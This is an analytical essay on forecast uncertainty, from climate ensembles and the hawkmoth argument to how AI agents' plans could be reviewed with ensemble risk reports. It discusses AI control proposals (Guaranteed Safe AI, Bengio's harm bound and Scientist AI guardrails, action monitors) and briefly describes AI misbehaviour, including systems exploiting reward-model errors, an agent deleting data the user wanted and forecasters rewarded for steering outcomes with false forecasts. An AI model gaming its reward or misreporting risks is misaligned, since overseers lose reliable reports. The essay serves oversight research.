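Stainforth and three colleagues argued in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (2007) that a climate ensemble can't supply a probability for the real world. The future climate will be unlike any on record, so scientists have no past errors from the same conditions with which to correct the models. All the models also leave out or simplify important processes, and taking a weighted average doesn't fix that. In their view, an ensemble can still show a minimum range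 of uncertainty, because outcomes that credible models produce can't be dismissed, but the full range may be wider.

Counting model versions also gives an arbitrary answer, because the result depends on how someone chose the versions. Suppose a modeller knows only that climate sensitivity is between 2 and 5 °C, and builds versions spaced evenly over that range. A third of them have a sensitivity above 4 °C. Another modeller spaces the versions evenly in λ, the heat loss per degree. Since λ is 3.7 divided by the sensitivity, the same range runs from 0.74 to 1.85, and only the sixth of versions with λ below 0.925 have a sensitivity above 4 °C. The first modeller therefore reports twice the risk of a sensitivity above 4 °C, although both used the same physics and covered the same range.

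In *Predicting weather and climate* (2010), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that the share of climate models with a given result is not a fair estimate of its probability. Each modelling centre tries to build the best model it can, and nobody chooses the collection to represent the range of models that might be right. Models may also agree simply because they share a mistake.

### Fish in a pond

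Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith made a more radical argument in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014). They claimed that in a nonlinear system even a tiny error in the model can make its probabilities badly misleading. Their example is the number of fish in a pond, as a share of the maximum. If the share is x this season, the model predicts that next season's will be

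y = 4x(1 − x)

The real fish follow a slightly different rule, which can be written as

y − 0.02y(1 − y)

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in one step. When both start at 0.2, the model gives 0.29 after three seasons and the pond has 0.27. After seven, the model gives 0.11 and the pond has 0.37.

An ensemble does not help, because every member follows the same wrong rule. If the members start between 0.1999 and 0.2001, they all end between about 0.10 and 0.12 after seven seasons. The forecaster would report near certainty that the share will be below 0.2, when it will actually be almost 0.4. Supporters of the argument call this the hawkmoth effect. It is a counterpart to the butterfly effect, but the small error is in the equations instead of the starting state.

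William Goodwin and Eric Winsberg replied in *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2016) that climate scientists don't use their models in this way. The fish forecaster predicts the state of the pond in a particular season, whereas a climate projection concerns long-term averages. In *An antidote for hawkmoths* (2019), Winsberg, Lukas Nabergall and Alejandro Navas added that no theorem shows that small model errors typically have such effects in nonlinear systems. An example of a harmful error doesn't show that most errors are harmful.

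The fish support the first point. Over a very long time, the average share is 0.5 in the model. A first-order calculation for the pond gives

0.5 − 0.02 × ⅛ = 0.4975

where ⅛ is the long-run average of y(1 − y) in the model. The model that failed completely after seven seasons gets the average right to within half a per cent.

The reply weakens the hawkmoth argument as a general objection to climate projections, but it does not answer the simpler objections. An error in λ changes the long-run average itself, and models may share that error. For global temperature, scientists can limit it with an energy budget, a century of measurements and evidence from past climates. A probability based on this evidence is still a judgement, but a well-informed one. Local projections have much less evidence behind them. The UK Climate Projections of 2009 gave probabilities for changes in temperature and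 rainfall on a 25-kilometre grid as far ahead as the 2080s, and Frigg, Smith and Stainforth argued that the models could not support that precision. They are probably right about the local figures, because a model that misplaces a storm track, for example, can get a region's rainfall wrong without much effect on the global mean.

### Ranges of possibility and storylines

If the evidence does not support a probability, scientists can report what is possible. The philosopher Gregor Betz recommends in *What's the worst case?* (2010) that they separate the outcomes they have shown to be possible from those they can't rule out. The worst simulated outcome belongs to the first group, so planners who treat it as the worst case ignore the outcomes in the second group. Betz later pointed out that a simulation doesn't always prove that an outcome is possible, because models contain assumptions that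 scientists know are false.

In 2021, the IPCC projected a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under SSP5-8.5. It added, without giving a probability, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists understand too little about how ice sheets break up. The designer of a coastal nuclear power station can use this warning without knowing whether the risk is one in 20 or one in 1,000.

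Joel Katzav and colleagues compared the options in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections and some alternatives* (2021). They prefer the view that current theory and evidence basically rule out giving probability distributions for future climate. They also discuss a more permissive view, which allows scientists to give a distribution if it rests on suitable expert judgement and they recognise the risks of using it. The IPCC's likelihood ranges fit the permissive view better. Katzav and colleagues also consider imprecise probabilities, such as "between 5 and 30 per cent", but favour statements of possibility.

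A range of possible values, like the plume graph of a weather ensemble, doesn't show which values occur together. Theodore Shepherd and colleagues proposed storylines instead, in *Storylines: an alternative approach to representing uncertainty in physical aspects of climate change* (2018). A storyline is a physically consistent account of how past events unfolded or future ones might. Scientists who write one explain what drives the events and whether those drivers are plausible, but they don't start by assigning a probability.

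Giuseppe Zappa and Shepherd worked out an example for winter rainfall around the Mediterranean. Models disagree about how much drier the region will become, and much of the disagreement comes from two distant influences: how strongly the air high above the tropics warms, and whether the ring of winds around the Arctic stratosphere strengthens or weakens. Combining a high and a low value of each gives four storylines, and the region dries most when the tropical warming is strong and the winds strengthen. Averaging all the models would hide these differences, just as averaging two separate groups of forecast storm tracks gives a path that no forecast in either group follows.

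A water company can test a planned reservoir against all four storylines. If the reservoir is adequate in all four, the company doesn't need to know their probabilities. If it fails only in the driest, the company has to decide whether to pay for a larger reservoir, and it can't apply the cost-loss rule without a probability, which the storylines don't provide. Its engineers will then probably make up a probability, as Schneider feared, or ask a climate scientist for a judgement.

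## How would an AI system report the consequences of a plan as a distribution?

A person reviewing an AI system's plan today usually sees a list of actions. Coding agents such as Claude Code can list their planned steps and wait for approval, but the reviewer has to work out the possible consequences alone.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that picks out an agent's most consequential decisions and shows the user the evidence for each. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session may delete saved data that the user wanted to keep. The monitor directs the user to that decision but doesn't estimate how likely the data is to be lost.

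*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may need information about uncertainty to oversee AI effectively. In its radiology example, an AI tool gives the probability that a head scan shows bleeding. That probability concerns the patient's present condition, which doctors can investigate further. Someone reviewing a plan needs to know how likely each outcome is if the plan goes ahead, and no widely used plan-review tool appears to provide this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviewed research up to August 2026 and found better evidence that agents had gained new ways to act than evidence that anyone could independently verify the results.

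### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The nearest proposals come from AI safety research. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three parts. A world model predicts how an AI system's outputs will affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then tries to prove that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model, or to calculate an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

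"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. A learned weather ensemble such as AIFS ENS would be near the bottom. Forecasters trust it because they have checked its forecasts, and a world model for plans would need either a similar record or an audit.

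People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest assigning each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check the plan against all of them. This avoids guessing how likely each response is, but the result depends heavily on which behaviours are in the set. For example, very few plans will pass if the set includes sabotage by any employee.

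An obvious objection is that the world is too chaotic for such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For an error rate of one in 1,000, this gives 90 per cent after 100 steps but only 37 per cent after 1,000.

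They also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an agent can correct its course when something unexpected happens and needs only one route to its goal, while a reviewer has to know before the plan starts what else it might cause. Finally, they reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it lets the reviewer question those assumptions.

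### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out part of the verifier mathematically. They call a complete hypothesis about how the world works a theory, τ. If an agent takes action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows, one way to calculate the probability of harm under a theory is

P(harm | s, a, τ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, τ) × P(harm | s′)

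where the sum covers all possible next states. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 90 per cent, causes a delay with probability 8 per cent and corrupts a file with probability 2 per cent. If the probability of harm is zero after success, 5 per cent after a delay and 90 per cent after corruption, the total is 0.004 + 0.018, or 2.2 per cent.

Nobody knows which theory is true, so the system gives each one a prior probability and updates it with the data, D. The result is the theory's posterior probability, P(τ | D). The obvious summary is the average over all theories:

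P(harm | s, a, D) = Σ P(τ | D) × P(harm | s, a, τ)

If the true theory predicts harm and the others don't, the average probability of harm will be too low. Bengio and his co-authors compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The safe choice is to use the highest probability of harm given by any theory that fits the data well enough.

They rank the theories by posterior probability. A theory stays in the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let τ* be the true theory and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The main result is that if α < δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

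P(harm | s, a, τ*) ≤ the largest P(harm | s, a, τ) among the theories in the set

for every action and at every time.

In the proof, the true theory's posterior can fall by bad luck as data arrive, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it stays above that level, it is also above α. Because the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory then meets the condition for staying in the set. The largest probability of harm in the set is therefore at least as high as the true one.

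The observations don't have to be independent of one another, which is a real strength. But the bound has demanding assumptions:

- The true theory must be on the list of theories, with a prior above zero.
- The system must calculate the posteriors correctly.
- Every theory must give a probability of harm, so someone has to define harm or provide data about it.

No weather model would meet the first assumption, because all leave something out. In the fish example, a list that contained only the slightly wrong rule would give no guarantee. The choice of α also depends on the true theory's prior, which nobody knows. If that prior is one in a million and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below one in 20 million. The set may then include so many theories that, for almost any action, at least one predicts harm.

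Bengio and colleagues saw this problem in a test of their 2024 bound. In a simulated game, a player chose among the ten arms of a slot machine. The average payouts depended on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, so there were 1,024 theories of the payouts. The machine exploded if a payout was too high, and otherwise the game ended after 25 turns. A guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated probability of explosion was above a limit.

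Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small α prevented most explosions but blocked nearly every arm, so the player won little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the player often died. At values in between, this more cautious method had no clear advantage in this game over a guardrail that used the simple average, sometimes doing a little better and sometimes a little worse.

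Even a guardrail that knew the true theory often failed when the limit was 10 per cent. If each of 25 actions has a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93 per cent. A reviewer who approves a plan one step at a time can therefore accept a large total risk while seeing only a small risk at each step.

### From the bound to a guardrail

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and his colleagues have since made this kind of risk estimate part of a larger proposal for a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). To check another AI system's action, it would list the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that the action breaks at least one of them, and reject the action if that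 probability is too high. The researchers suggest adapting existing language models for this job in the short term, but acknowledge that these models are not perfectly reliable.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes how this might work for an agent proposing to install a software patch. The Scientist AI would forecast the consequences, and separate software would compare the forecast with safety thresholds set in advance. Depending on the result, the patch would go ahead, wait for further checks or human approval, or be withheld.

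In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build the system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that it started with $40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026 it secured another 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents LawZero's main technical result so far, a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that hides danger if it never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would push it to do that.

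The argument is about hidden goals, so it doesn't show that the forecasts will be right. Bengio and colleagues exclude from it mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also measure safety against the probabilities that the available data support, which may differ from the true ones. They specify what the software that prepares the training data must achieve, but don't give a complete method for building it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions experiments to test them.

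The guardrail in the 2026 design blocks an action if it raises the log-odds of harm, compared with abstaining, by more than a threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). A rise from 1 to 6 per cent increases them by 1.84, and a rise from one in 100,000 to six in 100,000 increases them by 1.79, although the first rise adds about 1,000 times as much expected loss. A reviewer who used the cost-loss rule would treat the two actions very differently, so they would need to see the probabilities as well as whether the action passed.

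The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded work closer to Dalrymple's proposal, in a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its present director, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme set out in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields. One part was meant to produce a general method for doing this, but ARIA stopped selecting teams for it in late 2025. The reason given in an interview that ARIA (2025) published was that the programme would probably have chosen no team, because ordinary progress in AI was expected to supply many of the necessary capabilities soon. The decision ended the part of the programme most likely to have produced a general-purpose plan checker, though it wasn't a rejection of the idea. A later update on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes more work on the programme's tools and a shift in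 its applications towards cybersecurity.

### An ensemble for a plan

These proposals mostly end with a decision to allow or block an action. A report modelled on a weather ensemble would instead show the reviewer the range of possible results. Nobody appears to have built such a report for plans in general, so this is a sketch. Suppose an AI system proposes to move a hospital's patient records to a new database over a weekend.

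The system would start with the facts it is unsure of, such as how many records are damaged and how fast the network will run. It would draw ten plausible combinations of values for them, like the different starting states in a weather ensemble.

It would then need several world models. One might simulate the database software in detail, another might be a statistical model of past database moves, and a third might be a language model that predicts what happens after each step. The models should differ in structure, because Palmer's objection to varying only a model's constants applies here too.

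The runs also have to include other people's responses. Some clinics may keep entering records after the hospital has told them to stop. The software supplier may answer an emergency call within an hour, or not until Monday. If the hospital has a record of how often such things happen, the system can draw responses at random in those proportions. If it has none, frequencies based on random draws would mean little, so the system should report the results separately for each response, as climate scientists do for each emission scenario.

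Next, the system would run the whole plan, including any fallback steps, in each world model and record what happened and why. It should use the same ten combinations of facts and responses in every model, so that any difference between the models' results isn't due to one of them getting worse starting conditions. It should also simulate leaving the records where they are, because the old database might fail too.

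Finally, the system would group the runs by results that matter to the hospital, such as whether doctors can read the records on Monday morning. It would report how often each result occurred in each model and describe the worst runs in full.

### Six per cent or thirty

Suppose the system uses five world models and runs the plan ten times in each, with these results:

| World model | Ready on Monday | Short delay | Severe loss of records |
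|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 36 (72%) | 11 (22%) | 3 (6%) |

The pooled risk of a severe loss is 6 per cent, but the risk is 30 per cent in model E and zero in the others. If the three losses had been scattered at random over the 50 runs, the chance of all three falling in the same model would be about 3 per cent. Model E therefore probably differs from the others in some way that affects the risk.

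Ten runs are too few to measure the risk in any one model. Three losses in ten runs are compatible with a true risk in model E of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Zero losses in ten runs, the result in each of the other models, is compatible with a risk of up to 26 per cent. More runs would narrow these ranges. But if the risk is really 30 per cent in model E and zero in the others, more runs would not change the pooled figure of 6 per cent or reduce the disagreement between the models.

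The 6 per cent also depends on giving each model equal weight. If w is the probability that model E is right, the risk of a severe loss is 0.3w, which is 1.5 per cent if w is 5 per cent and 15 per cent if w is 50 per cent. Suppose a severe loss costs 100, and extra backups that would prevent it cost 10. Under the cost-loss rule, the hospital should pay for the backups if the risk is above 10 per cent, which is the case when w is above one third. The decision therefore depends on how credible model E is, and a reviewer who sees only the pooled figure might not think to ask about that.

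The reviewer may also be able to find out whether model E is right. The records of the three bad runs might show that the old software locks files when two clinics save at the same moment, a fault the other models leave out. Engineers could test this on a copy of the database. If w is 20 per cent, the hospital's best choice without a test is to go ahead without the backups, at an expected loss of 6. With a conclusive test, it would buy the backups, which cost 10, only if model E is right. Its expected cost would then be 0.2 × 10, or 2, so the test is worth up to 4.

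If all five models had given a risk of 6 per cent, the pooled figure would have been the same, but finding out which model was right would not have helped with this decision. The reviewer therefore needs to see how much the models disagree as well as the pooled figure, because the disagreement shows whether further checking is worthwhile.

The 2024 bound by Bengio and his co-authors handles this disagreement differently. If each model has a prior of 20 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below 0.01, for instance 0.009. The table shows what happens as data make model E less likely, assuming the models' own risk figures are exact.

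| Posterior probability of model E | Average risk | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 30% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0% |

The bound stays at 30 per cent until model E becomes very unlikely, then drops straight to zero. Neither column is enough for the reviewer, because the average hides a serious risk in a plausible model, and the bound is the same whether that model has a probability of 20 or 2 per cent.

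### How well do AI systems forecast?

Such a report is useful only if its probabilities are roughly right. The best evidence on whether AI systems can estimate probabilities this well comes from asking them about real events that have not yet happened, because the outcomes cannot be in their training data.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark of this kind called ForecastBench. In its October 2025 results, the best AI model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, did better, with 0.081. The institute calculated that AI models would catch up in late 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Much stronger models have come out since, so the 2025 gap is a poor estimate of the current one.

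Results were similar in tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the site's professional forecasters beat the AI entrants in every quarter from the third of 2024 to the second of 2025. But in the summer of 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants in the Metaculus Cup.

The Brier score combines reliability and discrimination, so it doesn't show which of them the AI systems lacked. An older experiment suggests that reliability may be the easier part. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news and combined several forecasts from language models. Its probabilities were nearly as well calibrated as those of a human crowd, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149. If the same holds for newer systems, a reviewer may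 be able to trust that events given a 20 per cent probability happen about a fifth of the time, but the system may still miss warning signs that people would notice.

These results are encouraging for plan review, but most of the questions were about whether something would happen, such as a price rise or a certain election result. Skill at forecasting such events doesn't guarantee skill at predicting what a particular action would cause, which is what a reviewer wants to know.

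### Do different models make different mistakes?

Combining models helps most when their errors are independent. In the hospital example, suppose each model has a 20 per cent chance of overlooking a real danger. The chance that all five overlook it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent, if they fail independently, but 20 per cent if they always fail together. As with climate models, agreement between them may therefore be much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

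Shared errors have caused trouble with reward models, which are networks trained on human judgements to score an AI system's answers. When developers train the system to get high scores, it may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues tried to prevent this by combining several reward models. The combinations did better than single models, especially when the models had been trained separately from the start and not only in the last stage. But the systems still learned tricks that all the reward models overrated, such as formatting answers as lists. Thomas Coste and colleagues had better results the same year with cautious ways of combining the scores, such as using the lowest one. Taking the lowest score helps only when at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

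Language models share mistakes even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

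Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The five best models may therefore make a less varied ensemble than five mediocre ones.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect less than one such question, even if each model got three quarters of the questions wrong. Some of the 160 may have had a wrong official answer, but this probably does not explain all of them. On some of these questions, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

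A majority vote can't correct mistakes that most of the models share. In a test of 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. On about 14 per cent of questions, a report of the majority answer alone would have left out a right answer that at least one model gave.

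All these experiments used questions with known answers, so we can't assume the percentages apply to forecasts of a plan's consequences. But the results are a reason to build the ensemble from different kinds of world model. If models A to D in the hospital example were language models trained on much the same text, their four zeros might be little more evidence than a single zero. A simulation of the actual database software could be wrong too, but probably for different reasons.

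Asking another language model to check the forecast has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from the same company. It marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

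## Which conditions behind trustworthy weather probabilities hold for AI plans?

Forecasters trust weather probabilities because they have compared vast numbers of them with what happened. The comparison works because similar weather recurs, every forecast can be checked against an outcome, people don't choose the weather based on its forecast, and forecasts don't change the weather. AI plans meet these conditions only partly, and some kinds of plan meet them much more fully than others.

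### How many harmless cases show that a risk is low?

Suppose a reviewer wants evidence that a certain kind of plan causes serious harm less than once in 1,000 times. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance that n of them in a row pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, this chance has to be at most 5 per cent when p is 0.001, so

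n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

For any small rate, the number is roughly 3/p. A single harmful case raises the requirement from 3,000 to about 4,740.

A weather service collects thousands of temperature readings in a day, but a hospital may replace its records system once in a decade. Even a supplier that managed 100 such moves a year would need 30 years, and the moves would not be independent. If they came in 30 groups of 100 that shared a software version, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would carry about as much information as

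3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 275

independent moves. A perfect record would then show only that the risk is below about 1.1 per cent.

A reviewer can start with consequences that are frequent and quick to check. The hospital's plan also implies a probability that the copying finishes by Saturday night and, for each clinic, a probability that it loses access for more than an hour. If a system gives each of 100 independent events a 20 per cent probability, and that probability is correct, the observed frequency has a standard error of four percentage points. A hundred events are therefore enough to detect a system whose "20 per cent" events happen 40 per cent of the time.

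Old cases can add to the record, much as reforecasts do for weather models. The reviewer gives the system the documents that existed before a past move, asks for probabilities and compares them with the result. The system's training data must not contain the case or any later account of it, or the system may recall the result instead of predicting it. Private company records are therefore safer test material than famous failures.

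A good record on common events doesn't prove that a system can estimate rare harms, as weather ensembles have shown with record heat. But engineers can sometimes break a rare harm into less rare parts. Suppose the hospital can lose records only if the software locks a file and the backup then fails. If the software locks no files in about 60 trials, engineers can infer that it locks them less than 5 per cent of the time. If they then deliberately cause about 150 locks and the backup never fails, they can infer that it fails after a lock less than 2 per cent of the time. Together, these roughly 210 tests put the risk of a loss below 0.1 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence. The calculation leaves out every route to a loss that the engineers did not think of.

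### The plans nobody carries out

If a reviewer rejects a plan because the system gave it a 30 per cent risk of disaster, nobody finds out whether 30 per cent was right. Forecasts of high risk go unchecked, so a system that greatly overestimates the dangers of unusual plans could still have an excellent record of accuracy.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows that the missing outcomes also give forecasters a reason to mislead. A decision market is a prediction market on the results of each available option, and the organiser cancels the predictions for options not taken. In the paper's example, a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60 per cent chance and developer B an 80 per cent chance, while an expert believes the true figures are 70 and 80. The expert can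 earn a reward only by correcting A's figure, and only if the manager hires A. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. The expert can instead push B's figure below 70 per cent, so that the manager hires A and the expert collects the reward, even though B was the better choice.

Their remedy is to give every option some chance of selection and divide the score for the selected option by that chance. If option a has probability dₐ and its forecast has an expected score of sₐ, the total expected score is

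Σ dₐ × (sₐ / dₐ) = Σ sₐ

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by steering the choice. If the manager has a 95 per cent chance of hiring the favourite, the scores for the other developer count 20 times as much as usual. The manager also has a 5 per cent chance of hiring someone who is ten percentage points less likely to finish on time, which lowers the chance of finishing on time by half a point on average. Chen and colleagues prove that, whatever the scoring method, honesty can be the uniquely best policy in such a market only if every option has some chance of selection. As that chance approaches zero, the organiser's largest possible payout grows without limit.

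Random choice also fills the gap in the record by producing outcomes for options with poor forecasts. A hospital could choose at random between two reasonable weekends for its move, but not between a safe plan and one that might destroy its records. Hudson (2024) raises the same objection in *Joint Scoring Rules* and adds that very small probabilities would require enormous amounts of training data. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests that experts forecast a proxy instead, so that the decision maker can still pick the best option. For AI plans, the proxy could be the result of a trial on a copy of the database, since engineers can run that trial for every option.

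### Trying the other action

Software engineers can restore a saved state of the real system and try a different action, which weather forecasters can't do. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this method to measure how well AI models repair the failures of AI agents. The agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock records in a simulated online shop. After a failed run, a second model chose one step and a replacement action for it. The researchers restored the shop to its exact state before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent finish the task five times. They also replayed the original action as a placebo, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt anyway. When they chose steps at random and changed nothing, 27.7 per cent of the continuations succeeded.

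On 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the largest gain of the 13 models, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo (95 per cent interval 40 to 63), but the test was too small to rank the models. A plausible correction can also make things worse. In one case, the original action led to success in three of five continuations, and a model's replacement led to success in none.

In a part of the experiment closer to plan review, supervisor models saw each irreversible action just before the agent took it. They could replace one action per run, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol improved failing runs by 30.6 points in this role, compared with 45.2 points when it diagnosed the same runs afterwards. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference between them. For at least one model, then, the diagnosis score overestimated how well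 it could prevent failures.

Canale and Soulis scored repairs rather than probabilities, but the same method could check forecasts for a plan and its alternatives. An estimate of a 50 per cent chance has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five continuations and five points with 100. Good agents are harder to check this way because they leave fewer failures to study. An agent that completed 92 per cent of its tasks at the first attempt produced no usable failure in 210 attempts.

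Replay shows what would have happened in the simulator, which may differ from what would have happened in the hospital. It is therefore strong evidence about a database but weak evidence about the clinics that use it. In the simulated shop, for example, every action has a fixed effect and customers never complain. Zhu and Cai point out that people can't always reset physical consequences.

### The best-looking of 100 plans

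An AI planner may generate many plans, estimate the value of each and submit the one with the highest estimate. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 errors averages about 2.5, so the planner overestimates the value of the submitted plan by about 2.5 standard deviations, even though its estimates are right on average.

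James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are equally good, and the one that looks best falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The shortfall is smaller when the options differ in true value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

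The same thing happens to estimated risks. Suppose each of 100 plans has a 6 per cent risk of severe loss, and the planner simulates each one 50 times. Any given plan has a 4.5 per cent chance of showing no severe loss in its 50 simulations (0.94⁵⁰), so there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 plans shows none. The planner can then submit that plan with an estimated risk of zero, although its true risk is 6 per cent.

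Fifty new runs of the chosen plan would contain three severe losses on average, so they would usually reveal the problem. But new runs can't correct a fault in the world model, and a search through thousands of plans tends to find those whose dangers the model leaves out. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) includes a constructed example in which no policy has any effect, but the same model used to choose a policy predicts a gain from it.

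Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian corrections, which pull each estimate towards the average:

corrected value = μ + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (estimate − μ)

Here μ is the average true value of the plans, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If all plans are equally good, τ is zero and every corrected value is μ. If τ and σ are both 1, the highest estimate among 100 plans is typically about 3.5 above μ. The correction halves this to about 1.8, which matches the plan's true value on average.

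If all estimates are equally accurate, the correction doesn't change which plan comes first, but it matters to a reviewer deciding whether even the best plan is worth carrying out. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise finds that the right correction depends on the decision maker's aim, since choosing the best option and estimating its value accurately are different problems.

To apply the correction, the reviewer has to know how many plans the planner discarded and how much they varied. Another option is to have a separate system forecast only the submitted plan. If its errors are independent of the planner's, the selection bias disappears. But if the two systems' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.6, the second forecast still overrates the plan the planner ranked highest among 100 equally good ones by 0.6 × 2.5, or 1.5 standard deviations of the forecast error. Language models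 tend to share errors, so a second model from the same family may remove little of the bias.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A storm takes the same path whatever the forecast, but people who read a forecast about a plan may act on it. Suppose the hospital's clinics see the forecast probability p that the move will fail. If they expect failure, more of them keep using the old system, which makes failure more likely. Let the actual probability be

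f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

The only forecast that comes true is 40 per cent, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Such a forecast is called a fixed point.

The expected Brier score is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

In weather forecasting, the forecast can't affect the second term, so honesty gives the best expected score. Here the forecaster can also improve the score by making the outcome more predictable. In this example the sum simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p. The honest forecast of 40 per cent has an expected score of 0.24, while a forecast of zero has the best one, 0.20, even though the failure will then happen one time in five.

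The false forecast halves the risk of failure, so it may help the patients. But a reviewer who believes it will see no reason to pay for backups, even if a 20 per cent risk would justify them.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for predictions that influence what they predict. They call a prediction performatively optimal if it scores best when each possible prediction is scored against the outcomes it would itself produce. Here that prediction is zero. They call a prediction performatively stable if no other prediction would score better against the outcomes it produces, and here that prediction is 40 per cent.

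In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that the hospital example is not unusual. Every strictly proper score has situations where the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, and under fairly mild assumptions it almost never is. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the actual probabilities, which is about the distance produced by moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

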